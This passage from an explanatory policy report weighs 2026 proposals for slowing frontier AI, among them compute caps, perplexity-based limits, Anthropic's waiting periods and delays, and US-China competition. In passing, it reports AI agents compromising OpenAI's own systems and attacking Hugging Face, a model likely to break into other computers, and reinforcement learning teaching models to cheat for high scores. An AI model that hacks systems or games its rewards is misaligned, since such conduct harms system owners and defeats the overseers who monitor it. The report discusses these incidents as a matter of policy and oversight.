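A cap would limit the computing power a developer may use for AI research, including its experiments and the AI agents that run them. The developer could still use its other chips to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project favour such caps, whereas Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching improvements in safety. To block a model, someone must judge whether it is safe enough, and Lifland expects those judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. A cap avoids that dispute because an inspector can count chips without deciding whether a model is safe.

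OpenAI's experience in August shows why a cap would have to cover all of a developer's research. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra, the computing power it assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. But it assigned 17.2% more to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures imply the total fell by about 2%. The restriction therefore did very little to slow research, though it still made sense as a precaution because it moved work away from the model most likely to break into other computers.

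A cap would also become looser over time. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, noted that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of computing power. If researchers learn to get the same result with half the chips, a fixed cap would let them do twice as much. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and developers would dispute each reduction.

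Inspectors would also have to separate capability research from safety research and ordinary product work. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's progress on alignment was usually closely connected to general progress, and gives training on human feedback as an example. If a cap exempted safety research, every team would have a reason to classify its work as safety research.

### Limits based on perplexity

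Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If p is the probability it gave to the token that really comes next, then

loss = average of −log p, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

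Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that all developers should track this number. OpenAI measures the loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit not to pass a first limit until people can monitor AI much better, for example with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

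Such a limit could matter soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI acknowledges that its test contains little text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change may be an artefact of the measurement.

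Altman and Brockman adopted perplexity as a possible shared measure in their proposal of 30 November. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not name a first limit, say who would check it, or set a penalty for breaking it.

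On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the losses of the company's models and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026) argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's models support the claim that loss leaves out much of a model's capability. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4, it would have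 allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved before 2026.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading developers, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

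That extra effort might also be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat to get high scores, so a rule that led developers to rely on it more could make incidents like the attack on Hugging Face more likely.

Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the models that began solving open problems. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but each company would still be testing its models on its own private code. If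 the companies agreed, an outside evaluator could test every model on the same secret text.

Perplexity is therefore more useful as a warning than as the only limit, and Pachocki himself proposed combining it with other measurements. Publishing the figures has already given outsiders evidence of faster progress that they could not have obtained themselves, although OpenAI acknowledged that publishing them also shows competitors where it stands. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, and it did four days later.

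### What the delays are worth

In November, Anthropic took two steps that directly affect its own pace. It said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A commenter on that post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

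Lifland and colleagues used their model of AI progress to estimate how long these measures, and the longer waiting period Amodei wants in law, would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if kept up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
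| Anthropic's six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities generally | No separate estimate |

For the longer waiting period, they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which they call generous. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models. For the 14-day period, they assume that Anthropic keeps it up the whole time AI is taking over research, although the company has promised only an experiment. All the figures are medians of wide ranges, and they think their estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

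The six-week delay gives the rest of the world only two or three extra days because the research continues. While the large training run waits, Anthropic's staff and agents can keep testing ideas, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is true for Anthropic, which may be giving up half of a three-month lead.

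Gan's lower-risk figures give a rough idea of the benefit: 1.3 percentage points for a month's delay at all three developers and about 0.4 for a month's delay at one. At those rates, a law that delayed everyone by two months would be worth about 2.6 points, while a delay at Anthropic alone would be worth about 0.2 points if it lasted two weeks and about 0.03 if it lasted two or three days. These figures combine two uncertain models, so comparisons between them are more informative than the individual numbers. Anthropic's own steps may be worth even less if a rival is only weeks behind, because that rival would then reach the milestone first.

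This calculation covers only the time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its weights from theft, that could be worth more than the delay, since a stolen model would let a less careful group catch up at once. Besides changing its schedule, OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. It estimates that this ongoing monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

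### Why the leaders changed their minds

Amodei's two reasons, faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, also explain OpenAI's actions well. OpenAI shut down its training service because agents had compromised its own systems, and it restricted Astra after finding evidence about that model. It did both before Coxon's resignation and the alarm in Congress that September.

The leaders could also see the acceleration in their own companies. Before June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its researchers. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work, and the typical researcher used more than $600 of computing a day. The agents still did little of the high-level planning, and people had to step in during more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded.

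These reasons don't explain why four rivals spoke up on the same Saturday, and here Berkowitz emphasises politics. Data centres were unpopular, the midterm elections were seven weeks away, and members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Coxon's post, published four days before Amodei's essay, had added a great deal to this pressure. Calling for a slowdown themselves gave the companies a better chance of influencing the rules.

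After the elections on 3 November, Anthropic delayed a training run, both companies published data they had kept private, and Amodei proposed stricter laws than before. These actions are evidence against the call being a short-lived campaign trick, but not against it being part of a longer effort to shape the law, because the threat of regulation continued after the vote. The leaders may also have sincerely wanted a rule for everyone, since Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported days before the essay that AI executives increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own.

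Staff pressure is harder to separate from the leaders' own views. After 2023, chief executives knew that employees had power when they acted together, and more than a thousand employees had signed the July statement. But several of the leaders had signed it too, so it isn't evidence of who persuaded whom. At Anthropic, senior people already tended to be more worried than junior ones.

There is no public evidence that an investor, director or evaluator got any of the four leaders to make the call. Years of engagement probably had more effect on what the leaders proposed than on when they spoke. Amodei cited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack in his first essay and named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator. The AI Futures Project had written about waiting periods, which it called "deployment lags", before he proposed them. Without that work, a frightened executive might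 still have wanted to slow down but would have had fewer developed ideas about how. OpenAI's systems had been compromised, so it would have had to tighten security even without this engagement.

Public criticism of the draft bill that leaked in October may have changed Anthropic's position on state law. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. In 2025 he had opposed an attempt to block state laws, so the critics may only have brought him back to an earlier view. If they did influence him, they did so without giving Anthropic any money, staff or endorsement.

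Comparing companies doesn't settle how much engagement mattered. The pauses and delays described above were all at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have long had close ties to people who worry about AI. Musk, who endorsed the essay within an hour, announced no comparable step. But OpenAI and Anthropic also had the strongest models and serious incidents of their own, which would have given them reasons to act even without those ties.

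### Sacks on capture and China

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic on the evening of 12 September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. Regulatory capture here means companies shaping rules to protect themselves from competitors.

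The companies have partly met this challenge, since no law required Anthropic's six-week delay or OpenAI's pauses. But by the AI Futures Project's estimates, Anthropic's delay will barely affect when dangerous capabilities arrive. Someone who agrees with Sacks could fairly say that the companies have slowed down only enough to claim that they did.

The charge of regulatory capture fits some of the proposals better than others. Mandatory audits and resident evaluators could protect the leading companies because they cost a small company a larger share of its budget. A waiting period or a limit on capability holds back the leading companies and lets others catch up, so a company that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for one unless it thought its customers and brand would keep it ahead anyway.

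Sacks and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. President Trump raised a similar objection two weeks before he signed the Accord, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that going further would create a serious security risk. In his second essay, he estimated that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

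His answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the US can slow China in other ways, chiefly by restricting its access to chips. On these figures, the US would still be ahead after a two-month delay, though it would lose between a sixth and a third of its lead. The loss might be smaller in practice, because Chinese developers learn partly by imitating American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. This effect would weaken as Chinese developers made more discoveries of their own.

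### The AI Futures Project on an international agreement

Lifland and colleagues welcome the waiting period and Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, but think only an international agreement is likely to provide the many years they consider necessary.

They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if that failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

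If Amodei is right that a year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the danger, the proposed waiting period is a useful start, though two months is far less than he says he wants. If Lifland is right, even the whole American lead would be too short. The AI Futures Project's plan also has a practical weakness, because the US would have to decide whether China was negotiating in good faith while its own lead was shrinking, and a mistake in either direction could be very harmful.

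Small steps could still help with a later agreement. Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day experiment is worth doing partly as practice, because the company will learn how to keep a new model out of its own research and prove that it has done so. The US and China would each need the same kind of proof before relying on the other's promise to slow down. The employees who signed the July statement had asked for these tools, which the companies are so far testing mostly on themselves.
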